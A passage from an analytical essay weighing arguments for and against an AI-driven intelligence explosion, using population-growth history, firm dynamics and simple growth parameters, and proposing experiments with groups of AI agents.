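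The recent growth of the world economy, which Yudkowsky cited against Chollet, also counts against the claim that self-improving systems explode. The longer record is less favourable to the sceptic. Ord describes the economist Michael Kremer's finding that over the last million years the growth rate of the human population was roughly proportional to its size. More people had more ideas, and the resulting improvements in technology fed more people, so growth accelerated.

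Thorstad uses population growth as a warning. A well-known model from 1960 extrapolated the trend to an infinite population by 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the United Nations projection he cites has the population levelling off at around 11 billion by 2100. The two examples are consistent, because progress can accelerate while it keeps adding researchers and can stop accelerating when it no longer adds them. Better AI software would add researchers only as long as developers had enough computing power to run them and useful work for them to do.

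The market comparison leaves AI with three possible advantages: more faithful copies, faster cycles and cheaper trials. But a one-time gain in any of these does not raise φ. If a tenfold increase in speed also makes decay ten times faster, the system in the first example still levels off at 100, but sooner. If cheaper trials raise c tenfold and leave δ unchanged, the system levels off at 10,000. To raise φ, the advantages would have to keep growing as the systems improved, with each generation making the next cheaper to run or quicker to develop.

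Trammell expects coordination to be one of the advantages of AI researchers that arrives largely at once. New AI researchers can start with the same knowledge and share every experiment, so many more of them could work together than people can. They are also unlikely to leave and found competing laboratories. But they share biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. The market gets some of its variety from people who leave their firms to do things differently, and an AI developer would have to create that variety deliberately.

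Burtsev's model complicates the rejoinder, because a group of organizations can be self-amplifying even when none of its members is. Suppose each improvement at one of two laboratories leads to further improvements worth 0.7 as much at the same laboratory and 0.4 as much at the other. Progress at either laboratory alone would die out, but together each improvement leads to others worth 1.1 times as much, so progress compounds. An industry therefore need not stall just because individual firms do. The sceptic needs evidence from whole industries, which have so far relied on human researchers.

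### What each side would have to show

Someone who predicts an explosion would have to show that r stays above 1 through many doublings when AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips. Efficiency gains would also have to produce the abilities that further research needs. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI could become very good at easily checked work, such as speeding up code, without improving as much at the rest. If a program already runs at 50 per cent of its chips' maximum efficiency, for instance, better code can at most double its speed. The total would then grow in a short spurt until another part of the research held it back.

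To support the sceptic's conclusion, the argument from firms would have to show that r falls below 1, and that it does so early. Forethought calculates that if the first doubling of software took one month and r were 0.7, software would still improve about 30-fold in a little under a year before progress slowed much further. Ord notes that AI could also make research ten times faster without changing the shape of its growth, which would fit a decade of progress into each year. We cannot infer from the history of firms when AI progress will slow, because that depends on how hard AI research is and how many AI systems can do it at once.

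Experiments could reduce the uncertainty. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period, then improving the software that coordinates the agents and repeating the test. The sceptics' case would be stronger if groups of a thousand did hardly better than groups of a hundred and better coordination barely helped, and weaker if each improvement let much larger groups work productively.
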